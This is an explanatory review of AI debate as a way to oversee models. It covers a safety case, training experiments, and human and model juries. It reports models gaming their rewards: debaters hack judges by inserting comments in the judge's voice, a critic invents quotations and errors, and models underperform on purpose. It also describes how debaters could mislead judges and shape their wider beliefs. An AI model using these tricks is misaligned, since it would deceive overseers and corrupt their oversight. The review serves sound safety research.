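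Suppose Alice fills her arguments with jargon, and Bob could expose her errors if he learned to explain them in plain words. His first attempts are clumsy and the judge ignores them, so training doesn't reinforce them. He learns to complain about Alice's tone instead, because that sometimes sways the judge. An equilibrium in which both debaters are honest exists, but training may never lead Alice and Bob to it.

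*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* does not claim to solve this problem. Demski fell back on hoping that lies are harder to find during training than honest replies, even if a lie always exists. Demski compared the honesty that might result to a basin. A debater at the bottom who lies slightly more does slightly worse, and training steps are too small to carry the debater over the side.

Demski admitted that such assumptions would be "difficult to gain confidence in". The rules of a game are sometimes enough to prove that honesty is an equilibrium, but the lies a model finds in training also depend on the model, the judge, the questions and the training method. A stronger model may find lies that a weaker one missed. Demski thought standard debate probably has the same weakness, because people who describe its honest equilibrium also assume that misleading replies don't exist, which is a stronger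 assumption than that they are hard to find.

### Four claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for debate in 2025 at the UK's AI Security Institute. UK AISI imagines an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They have to defend four claims:

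1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
3. The error rate will not rise above ε while the system is in use.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the first claim, developers can observe that further training no longer helps. This shows only that the debaters have reached a local equilibrium, where small changes in strategy don't improve a debater's score, as with Alice's jargon. Developers must also show that the debaters haven't missed a much better strategy. UK AISI worries most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would score well so that training doesn't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use certain good counterarguments.

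Developers would therefore need evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward in this way, and nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If he still can't reduce her reward much, she was probably already playing close to her best. In small tests, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training corrected deliberate underperformance more slowly with weaker judges and with longer debates.

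The second claim is about the game itself. Developers can't compare the system's answers with the truth, so UK AISI compares them with the results of a hypothetical process that would take far too much computation to run. This process would split every claim in every possible way, down to the smallest parts, and have simulated human judges assess them all. Developers must argue that the process nearly always gives true answers, that small errors wouldn't change those answers, and that debate leads to the same ones. The judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic human mistakes would not.

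The imaginary process relies on factored cognition. A developer who used Demski's version of debate would need to defend the second claim differently, starting from the assumption that bad arguments have explainable flaws. The other three claims would stay the same.

To defend the third claim, developers keep holding debates about the agent's actions while it is in use and retraining it on the results. The fourth claim depends on how much harm a few mistakes can do. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 1% are mistakes, for an average of ten mistakes per run. If sabotaging a paper takes at least 50 bad actions, most runs are harmless. But one run in five could still contain 50 mistakes if the others contained none, so developers need to know how mistakes are spread across runs. UK AISI assumes each mistake is as harmful as one a skilled schemer would choose. It concludes that the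 argument "isn't that strong with current techniques".

### Early training experiments

The first experiments used multiple-choice questions about stories. In 2023, debate training at Anthropic produced no significant gain in judges' accuracy. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a gain of about four percentage points. Its debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the experiment could show that training made debates more informative, but not that it made a model's own answers more accurate.

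Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. Both debaters began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and a stronger model checked the simplest subclaims. Every training step moved Bob's estimates towards the stronger model's verdicts, and every fifth step also rewarded Alice for finding subclaims that Bob had misjudged and for reaching right answers. The debaters ended up either exploiting Bob's weaknesses or producing debates that carried no useful information.

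Guan and Hou argue that the failure has causes beyond the model's size, because rewards that make honesty an equilibrium don't guarantee that training can find that equilibrium. But their experiment is weak evidence about capable models. In tests without training, Bob sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the model may have been too weak to play the game.

### One model on both sides

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a far more capable model at Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who had argued with Demski for zero-sum scoring, is one of the authors. Each debate in their main experiment, published in August 2026, went as follows:

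1. Alice receives a competition-style maths problem, reasons privately, and writes out a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and her solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both parts and learns from both. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is a smaller model that stays the same throughout training. It could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The larger model started slightly below this level but soon passed it.

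During debate training, the researchers used the right answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained the same model in two other ways. In one, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the judge voted on Alice's solution without hearing from Bob. In the other, a program rewarded Alice for matching the right answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge's feedback could achieve.

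| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods:

```
(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6)  =  2.1 / 4.7  ≈  45%
```

Two percentage points is a small gain. For practical use, it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate as training continued, but fell without a critic. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training at that point.

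The comparison has some weaknesses. It rests on three training runs without a critic, four with debate and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower learning may therefore explain some of the delay in judge hacking.

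### How reliable the judge remained

An increase in Alice's reward can mean that she is solving more problems or that the judge is making more mistakes. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the true answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

```
MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN) )
```

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects. TN and FP are the numbers of wrong answers that it rejects and accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, 70 of them right:

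| | Before hacking | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| MCC | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Alice's reward has risen, but she solves no more problems than before. Something similar happened in the experiment without a critic, where the judge's MCC fell steadily. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

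Without a critic, Alice learned to hack the judge by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments after 30% of the training, and nearly all did after 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, Alice didn't develop these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge continued to check her work step by step.

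Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also learned to quibble about wording, for instance by asking whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. He was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely by the end. He learned the same behaviour when instructed to argue against Alice. Demski's payoffs were meant to make conceding worthwhile, but here conceding only lost Bob votes that he might have won by quibbling.

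### Had the debaters reached an equilibrium?

Two debaters may both be learning even when their win rate stays constant, because they may be improving at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Against the same version of Bob, later versions of Alice did better until about 40% of the way through training. Bob's improvement became inconsistent after about 25%. The debaters also showed no clear sign of cycling, in which each new strategy loses to an older one.

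This supports the view that training had reached a local equilibrium. It provides little evidence about the global equilibrium that UK AISI requires, because versions from nearby points in training behave similarly, and a strategy that none of them had used would not show up.

Another test suggests that Bob could have done better. Kenton and colleagues gave him solutions from a fixed version of Alice and rewarded him based on the true answers. He learned to tell whether her answer was right reasonably well, but improved only slowly when he had to persuade the judge to reach the correct verdict. They don't know whether this was because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or because the judge was too hard to persuade.

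That result bears on Demski's assumption that a good explanation of a flaw will convince the judge. Bob could learn which answers were wrong but had trouble learning how to convince the judge. This may have been harder because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was sound. Even after Bob had exposed a faulty step, the judge might still have had to solve the problem to find out whether the answer was wrong too.

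### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice learned to hack this judge very quickly. The judge remained more reliable and accuracy was higher with a critic, and both were best when Alice could also reply to the critique. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched what the ordinary judge had achieved with a critique alone. Adding the reply did not help the ordinary judge.

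Elasky and colleagues had found that replies made little difference to verdicts on debates between untrained models, but left open whether they would matter in training. Replies did matter here when the judge was weak, even though both debaters behaved badly. Bob invented quotations and falsely said that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations. Bob easily swayed the judge when Alice couldn't answer him, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when she could.

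In a further experiment, Alice's instructions were to give a wrong answer. At first she did, and sometimes gave herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training, she ignored the instruction, and her peak accuracy was about the same as usual. The same happened with the ordinary judge and no critic, so the reward caused this, not debate in particular. Debate still led to higher peak accuracy and a more reliable judge.

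With the weakened judge, the researchers also told Bob to get the judge to reach wrong verdicts. Alice became about as accurate as in an ordinary debate, but Bob kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him. Training didn't discourage these inventions because they won votes. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since training may overcome an instruction more easily than a tendency the model has already learned.

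### A critic without a word limit

In all these debates, Bob lost part of his reward if he exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, his critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer texts. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some way. Even with the 150-word limit, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy remained stable.

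Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain why they accept a critic who lies. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's honesty matters only if it affects hers. They compare him to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. Bob didn't meet even this standard, because he often relied on bold type and talk of catastrophic flaws. The setup also favours Bob, because he can fit his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write one that will withstand whatever he says.

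The 150-word limit protects the judge but also restricts honest critics. Demski's case for debate requires that someone can explain what is wrong with a bad argument, and under this training method the explanation has to fit within that limit. 150 words may be enough for many errors in competition maths, but would often be too few for a mistake in a research project, where the critic may have to explain the method before explaining what went wrong.

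Simpler remedies did worse. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and chose one, hacking developed faster than when it judged a single solution. The researchers also made Alice write in short numbered steps, hoping these would be easier for the judge to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly, possibly because the format interfered with her reasoning. This is slight evidence against breaking arguments into checkable pieces, though Alice was only formatting a solution and nobody challenged her on a particular step.

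### Why other experiments had different results

Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment with a similar design but a less encouraging outcome. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to win with baseless criticisms and judge hacking got worse. Accuracy can rise even while judge hacking worsens. Suppose a misled judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The judge is very unreliable, but a right answer is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so Alice still learns to answer correctly.

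The problems in that experiment were also easier. The model could already solve most of them, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave it room to improve. On such problems, Bob may gain less from becoming better at maths than from becoming more persuasive. Google DeepMind's harder problems gave both debaters more to learn.

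Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the critic's role in 2026 by imitating training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model gave the probability J that the solution was right after reading each exchange. A perfectly trained Alice would choose the solution a that does best against its most damaging critique c:

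```
choose a to maximise   min over c  J(a, c)
```

The researchers used a milder version, in which each side picks the best of a few random samples. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best reduced accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic prevented this, but critiques chosen for their effect on the judge worked no better than randomly chosen ones. Replies improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

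If the same held in real training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid teaching Bob to hack the judge. But in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than no critic at all. This may be partly because the two experiments put very different pressure on Alice. Picking the best of ten draws from 50 solutions raises her chance of choosing the judge's favourite from 2% to 18%, but each of the 50 is something the untrained model would have written anyway. During a long training run, she can discover what a fixed critic never notices and use it on every problem.

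Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that carry over from one question to another. Its main tests covered only 28 questions, too few to reveal a small benefit from better critiques. To save money, it turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Critics therefore often named several false flaws before a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

Differences between judges may matter as much as differences in method. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether hacking depends on the judge's ability or on the gap between judge and model. Wang trained two small models on school maths problems, without a critic, in 12 combinations of model and judge. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, with each of three Qwen judges.

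| Judge's parameters | Answers accepted, before → after training | Answers actually right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

All three judges were larger than the model, so a judge can be hacked without being the weaker party. The largest judge accepted a solution from the other model that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Across the 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less in the end.

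It is less clear what determines how soon a judge is fooled. A judge with a large lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a more capable judge with a smaller lead. This contradicts the idea that the size of the lead determines the timing, but with only 12 combinations, Wang could not separate the effect of the lead from that of the judge's own ability. If the judge's own ability matters most, a critic should help to the extent that it makes the judge better at recognising wrong answers. Wang's experiments had no critic, so they did not test this.

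### Are lies harder to find?

One Google DeepMind experiment bears on Demski's fallback hope. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. The model that learned from true answers then earned much less reward on new problems than on its training problems. The gap was much smaller for the model that learned from the judge without a critic, because what it had learned about how to earn reward from the judge carried over to new problems. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

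For judges of this kind, a dishonest strategy may therefore be easier to learn than an honest one. A debater needs to discover a trick like writing comments in the judge's voice only once, but has to find a real flaw afresh in every solution. Debate seems to have made such tricks less rewarding for Alice, perhaps because Bob could respond to them, though Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why the judge stayed reliable. Bob, however, kept bluffing before the weakened judge even when Alice could reply. These were maths problems, where a judge can check a claim by calculation. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions without a definite answer.

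## Can a judge's predictable errors be corrected?

Weaknesses that a judge shows on every problem do more harm than occasional errors, because holding more debates does not remove them. The models trained by Kenton and colleagues seem to have exploited weaknesses of this kind.

### Slips and biases

Random errors vary from one occasion to the next. For example, a tired judge might misread a sentence that they would read correctly the next day. Systematic errors recur under the same conditions, as when a judge trusts any claim that comes with a precise figure.

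Averaging reduces random error. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2022) states the Condorcet jury theorem. If reviewers independently judge a yes-or-no question and each is right more often than not, adding reviewers makes their majority more accurate.

Suppose a judge is right in 70% of debates on ordinary questions, but in only 40% of debates where the wrong answer comes with a precise figure. Developers run each debate several times with this judge and take the majority verdict. The table shows how often the majority is right if the verdicts on a given question are independent.

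| Debates held | Ordinary question | Wrong answer has a precise figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 7 | 87% | 29% |
| 21 | 97% | 17% |

Taking the majority verdict from repeated debates corrects occasional errors on ordinary questions, where most verdicts are right. But when the wrong answer includes a figure, most verdicts are wrong, so repetition makes a wrong result more likely. If the figure misled the judge every time, 21 debates would give the same wrong verdict as one.

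Suppose one question in ten involves such a figure by chance. The judge is then right in 67% of single debates, and repeating debates looks worthwhile. But training rewards debaters for winning, so a debater with a wrong answer learns to put a precise figure in every argument. Every question then belongs in the right-hand column. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same danger in AI systems that do safety research, where optimisation shifts mistakes towards the kinds that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

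Michael and colleagues looked at why human judges chose wrongly in their debates. In 38% of these cases, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 17% the judge had misread the question. Rhetoric or style had swayed the judge in only 8%. Most of these errors look like slips that another judge might not have made. But the debaters had not been trained against these judges, and such training can make these errors more regular. For example, if people often overlook a point in the middle of a long speech, a dishonest debater can learn to make long speeches.

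### Errors with a known cause

Developers can sometimes cancel a bias once they know what causes it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a small Llama model judged debates correctly 83.3% of the time when the argument for the right answer came first and 42.4% of the time when it came second. Without knowing the right answer, developers can show the judge each debate in both orders and distrust any verdict that changes. This prevents either side from gaining by speaking first, but the model is still a poor judge, with an average accuracy of about 63%.

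Varying what the judge sees can also help when the cause of its errors is less clear. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* revisited the 2018 experiment in which debaters revealed an image's pixels to a judge. As the agents became more capable, results got worse with a single consultant but stayed level with debate. But debate was barely more accurate than showing the same judge many random selections of pixels and combining its answers. Random selections may mislead the judge too, but in different ways, so the errors partly cancel. In debate, the opponent seems to have helped mainly by limiting how far an agent could exploit the judge.

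The same experiment tested correcting the judge directly, by training it on the pixels the agents chose. Debate and consultancy were then about equally effective. Correcting a judge this way requires examples with known answers, which developers lack for the questions where they most need debate.

Other biases may have gone unnoticed, or may persist even after someone points them out. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, and consider the psychology of these judgements strikingly under-examined.

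### When the judge hears whole arguments

A tree of small questions can offer a way around a judge's bias. In the adding example, Bob claimed that the last four numbers, 8, 5, 1 and 7, add up to 22, because 8 and 5 make 14. If the judge also always thinks that 8 and 5 make 14, Alice can group the numbers differently. She says that 8 and 1 make 9, that 5 and 7 make 12, and that 9 and 12 make 21. The judge can check all of this without adding 8 and 5.

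The tree also gives Bob a way to deceive the judge. If he speaks first, he can build his false total on the one sum that the judge gets wrong, and Alice cannot expose the false total by leading the judge down to that sum. A debate that can reach more small questions gives a liar more chances to find one that the judge answers wrongly.

Without a tree, the judge has to assess whole arguments, and a debater can correct the judge's mistake only by making another argument to the same judge. The bias that caused the mistake therefore also determines whether the correction works. Suppose the judge believes whoever sounds more confident. The honest debater explains that confidence proves nothing, but the liar replies, even more confidently, that the honest debater is desperate, so the judge still believes the liar.

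Demski's assumptions require that every bad argument has a defeater that convinces the judge, so they cover only biases that explanation can correct. The judge who approved any route described as "democratic" had a bias of this kind. If explanation does not correct a bias, no scoring rule can help, because every score depends on that judge's verdicts.

An honest debater can sometimes win despite a judge's bias by making a point that the bias doesn't affect. If the judge irrationally distrusts Sally, the first AI can defend the kitten by saying that the new flat allows cats, provided this is true. But finding a sound reply that avoids the bias is harder than finding any sound reply.

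### Allowing for a few wrong answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate, suggests a rule that lets the honest side win despite some systematic errors. He starts from a tree with human answers at the ends of its branches, and assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of the questions wrongly, although nobody knows which ones.

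Under the new rule, Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all possible questions and rewrite the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may rewrite 100 answers. Alice argues that most of 1,000 studies support her claim, and the judge agrees that 650 do. Even if Bob reverses 100 of these answers, 550 studies still support her, so she wins. If she relies instead on a 20-step proof, Bob can rewrite the answer about one step, and she loses even if the proof is correct. The rule protects against unknown errors by rejecting arguments that a few errors could overturn.

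Bob's list of questions could be far too long to write down. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob before the debate begins. Whenever the judge answers a question, someone asks the copy whether to reject the answer. Developers also test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. The copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to avoid this. It is also unclear how well the rule works when the debaters have limited computing power.

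The 1% error rate also depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people are right about 99% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters could steer nearly every debate towards the other 1%, and the judge would then nearly always be wrong. Developers could instead count errors among the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, which they can observe, but they would still have to assume that errors are rare among those questions.

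In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no independent source of true answers. Dai also worried that a claim might depend on only a tiny share of the possible questions. If only 80 of the 10,000 questions bear on Alice's claim, Bob can rewrite all 80 answers, and she cannot win however good her evidence is.

In reply to the question about measurement, Irving said that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes produce more accurate answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the AI system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving acknowledged that this second method would set ε according to competitiveness rather than safety.

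The proposal needs many separate answers, so that some can be wrong without changing the result. Demski's judge may give only one answer that matters, which is whether an argument is convincing. If Bob could rewrite that answer, he would always win. Developers would need several judges to get several answers about the same whole argument.

### Juries of people

Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the three researchers call urgently for solutions and argue on theoretical grounds that varied juries could reduce the risk. They also predict that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias.

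Variety among jurors protects a jury only if no single argument can appeal to most of their biases at once. Suppose one juror trusts precise figures, another trusts long answers, and a third trusts confident speakers. A liar who relies only on a precise figure wins one vote, but would win all three if every juror trusted figures. A liar who gives a long, confident answer full of precise figures could win all three votes even from the varied jury.

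UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research priorities, treats the design of such juries as an open problem. Its questions include whether it helps to give confident judges more weight, combine several people's verdicts, or let people discuss a case before they decide.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested all three. The questions were again about little-known developments such as supersonic passenger flight. For the voting results, the researchers sorted 216 people who had judged debates separately into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. In weighted voting, each person's vote counted in proportion to their stated confidence, so one person with a confidence of 95 would outvote two with 40 and 45.

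Weighted voting gave the right answer for 45.8% of the groups before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, a statistically significant rise. The table divides the groups by whether most members started with a correct general belief about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist.

| Belief of most members | Groups | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 26 | 31 |
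| Mistaken | 36 | 7 | 16 |
| All groups | 72 | 33 | 47 |

Debate helped both kinds of group, but groups with a mistaken majority were still wrong more often than right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that debate also raised accuracy on COVID-19 claims, by up to 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views but by only 4.7 for sceptics.

Reading the debate accounts for most of the rise of almost 20 points. Individuals in the three experiments that supplied the groups were right about 59% of the time after a debate, so voting probably added only a few points. Weighting the votes added even less. After the debate, a simple majority was right for 45 groups and a weighted vote for 47.

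More confident verdicts were more likely to be right. Among people who had read a debate on the question they judged, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Developers could set aside the less confident verdicts, but this would discard most of the verdicts. However, people who questioned a single consultant became much more confident without becoming more accurate. If confident votes count for more, debaters also have an additional reason to make their supporters feel certain.

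Discussing a debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then talked it over for three to ten minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

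People may also do well in such experiments because they know things that the models don't. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding, and found that such knowledge had probably contributed to the results. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Panels of models

AI judges are much cheaper than people, so the researchers could test them on a larger scale. Uniform panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Mixed panels drew on five models, and each judge had a different persona. The researchers told some judges on every panel to hold a correct belief about the topic and the others to hold a mistaken one. On about half the panels, mistaken judges outnumbered correct ones by one, so accuracy started near 50% in most cases.

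| Panel | Method | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | none held |
| 7 copies | Majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | none held |
| 3 copies | Weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | none held |
| 7 copies | Weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | none held |
| 3 copies | Discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies | Discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
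| 3 copies | Discussion, agreement required | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 mixed models | Discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 mixed models | Discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

No method significantly improved the panels' accuracy overall. The seven mixed models gained a statistically significant six points during discussion, but part of that gain only recovered accuracy they had lost during the debate. Requiring three copies to agree significantly reduced their accuracy.

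A majority vote mostly reproduced the majority's initial belief. When two of three copies began with the mistaken belief, the panel was right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. With four mistaken copies out of seven, accuracy rose only from 16.7% to 20.7%. Adding judges did little because the new ones were copies of the same model with the same belief.

During discussion, judges tended to join the majority. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the majority. Correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones in uniform panels, but less often in mixed panels:

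| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Mistaken minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The researchers suggest that the pattern in uniform panels may challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the evidence for this is weak. The differences within uniform panels were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, although the difference between uniform and mixed panels of seven was. The judges with mistaken beliefs may also have followed their instructions more stubbornly. These were also discussions among judges, who had no reward for exposing each other's errors.

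Models may share errors even when nobody tells them what to believe. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared juries of models with the best single judge on several sets of grading tasks, and no jury was significantly more accurate. A model called Jev was confident but wrong in 83 cases where every other judge had also given a verdict. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong in some of these cases, but a jury offers little protection against the real errors.

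The case for varied juries remains largely untested. The mixed panels differed in both models and personas, so it is unclear which made discussion more useful. The researchers tested voting only with uniform panels, although voting was the best method for people and should in theory help most with mixed panels. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

Each debater in these experiments argued for an assigned statement and had not been trained against the juries, so the results show how juries cope with typical arguments. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial that a jury also withstand the worst claims a dishonest debater could find. To test this, researchers could train debaters against a varied jury and measure whether they learn to mislead most of its members.

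### What else the judge comes to believe

Even if all these problems were solved and the judge always reached the right verdict, the judge would still learn other things from the debate. Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a correct verdict does not determine what those things are. A debater usually has many honest arguments that would win, and can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them, and in what order.

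For example, a town council asks whether a bridge needs repairs, and the right answer is yes. An honest debater can win by describing the rust on the bolts, with or without naming the company that fitted them. Both arguments are true and lead to the same verdict. But if the debater names the company, the councillors may also decide never to hire it again, although they have heard nothing about the rest of its work.

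Holland and colleagues distinguish a debater's performance on the task, such as its chance of winning, from any further aim it pursues through the conversation. They analysed a version of doubly-efficient debate mathematically and found a range of strategies that serve such an aim while still performing well enough on the task. Debaters can still choose among such strategies when the rules require each report to be accurate.

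Demski's defeaters offer no protection here, because they expose bad arguments and these arguments are good. The opponent also has little reason to object, because pointing out that the company's name is irrelevant would not change the verdict about the bridge, and so would gain the opponent no points under most scoring rules. Debaters may have more of this freedom in Demski's version of debate, where they can say anything that might persuade the judge, than in the version Holland and colleagues analysed, where the debater mostly reports probabilities.

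Holland and colleagues propose giving the opponent a larger role in cross-examination and checking for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds. The check narrows the strategies available to a debater with a further aim, but makes more work for the judge. It limits only the kind of strategy they studied. It also relies on comparing the debater's reports with human judgements about the same series of steps, and a debate about whole arguments has no such series.
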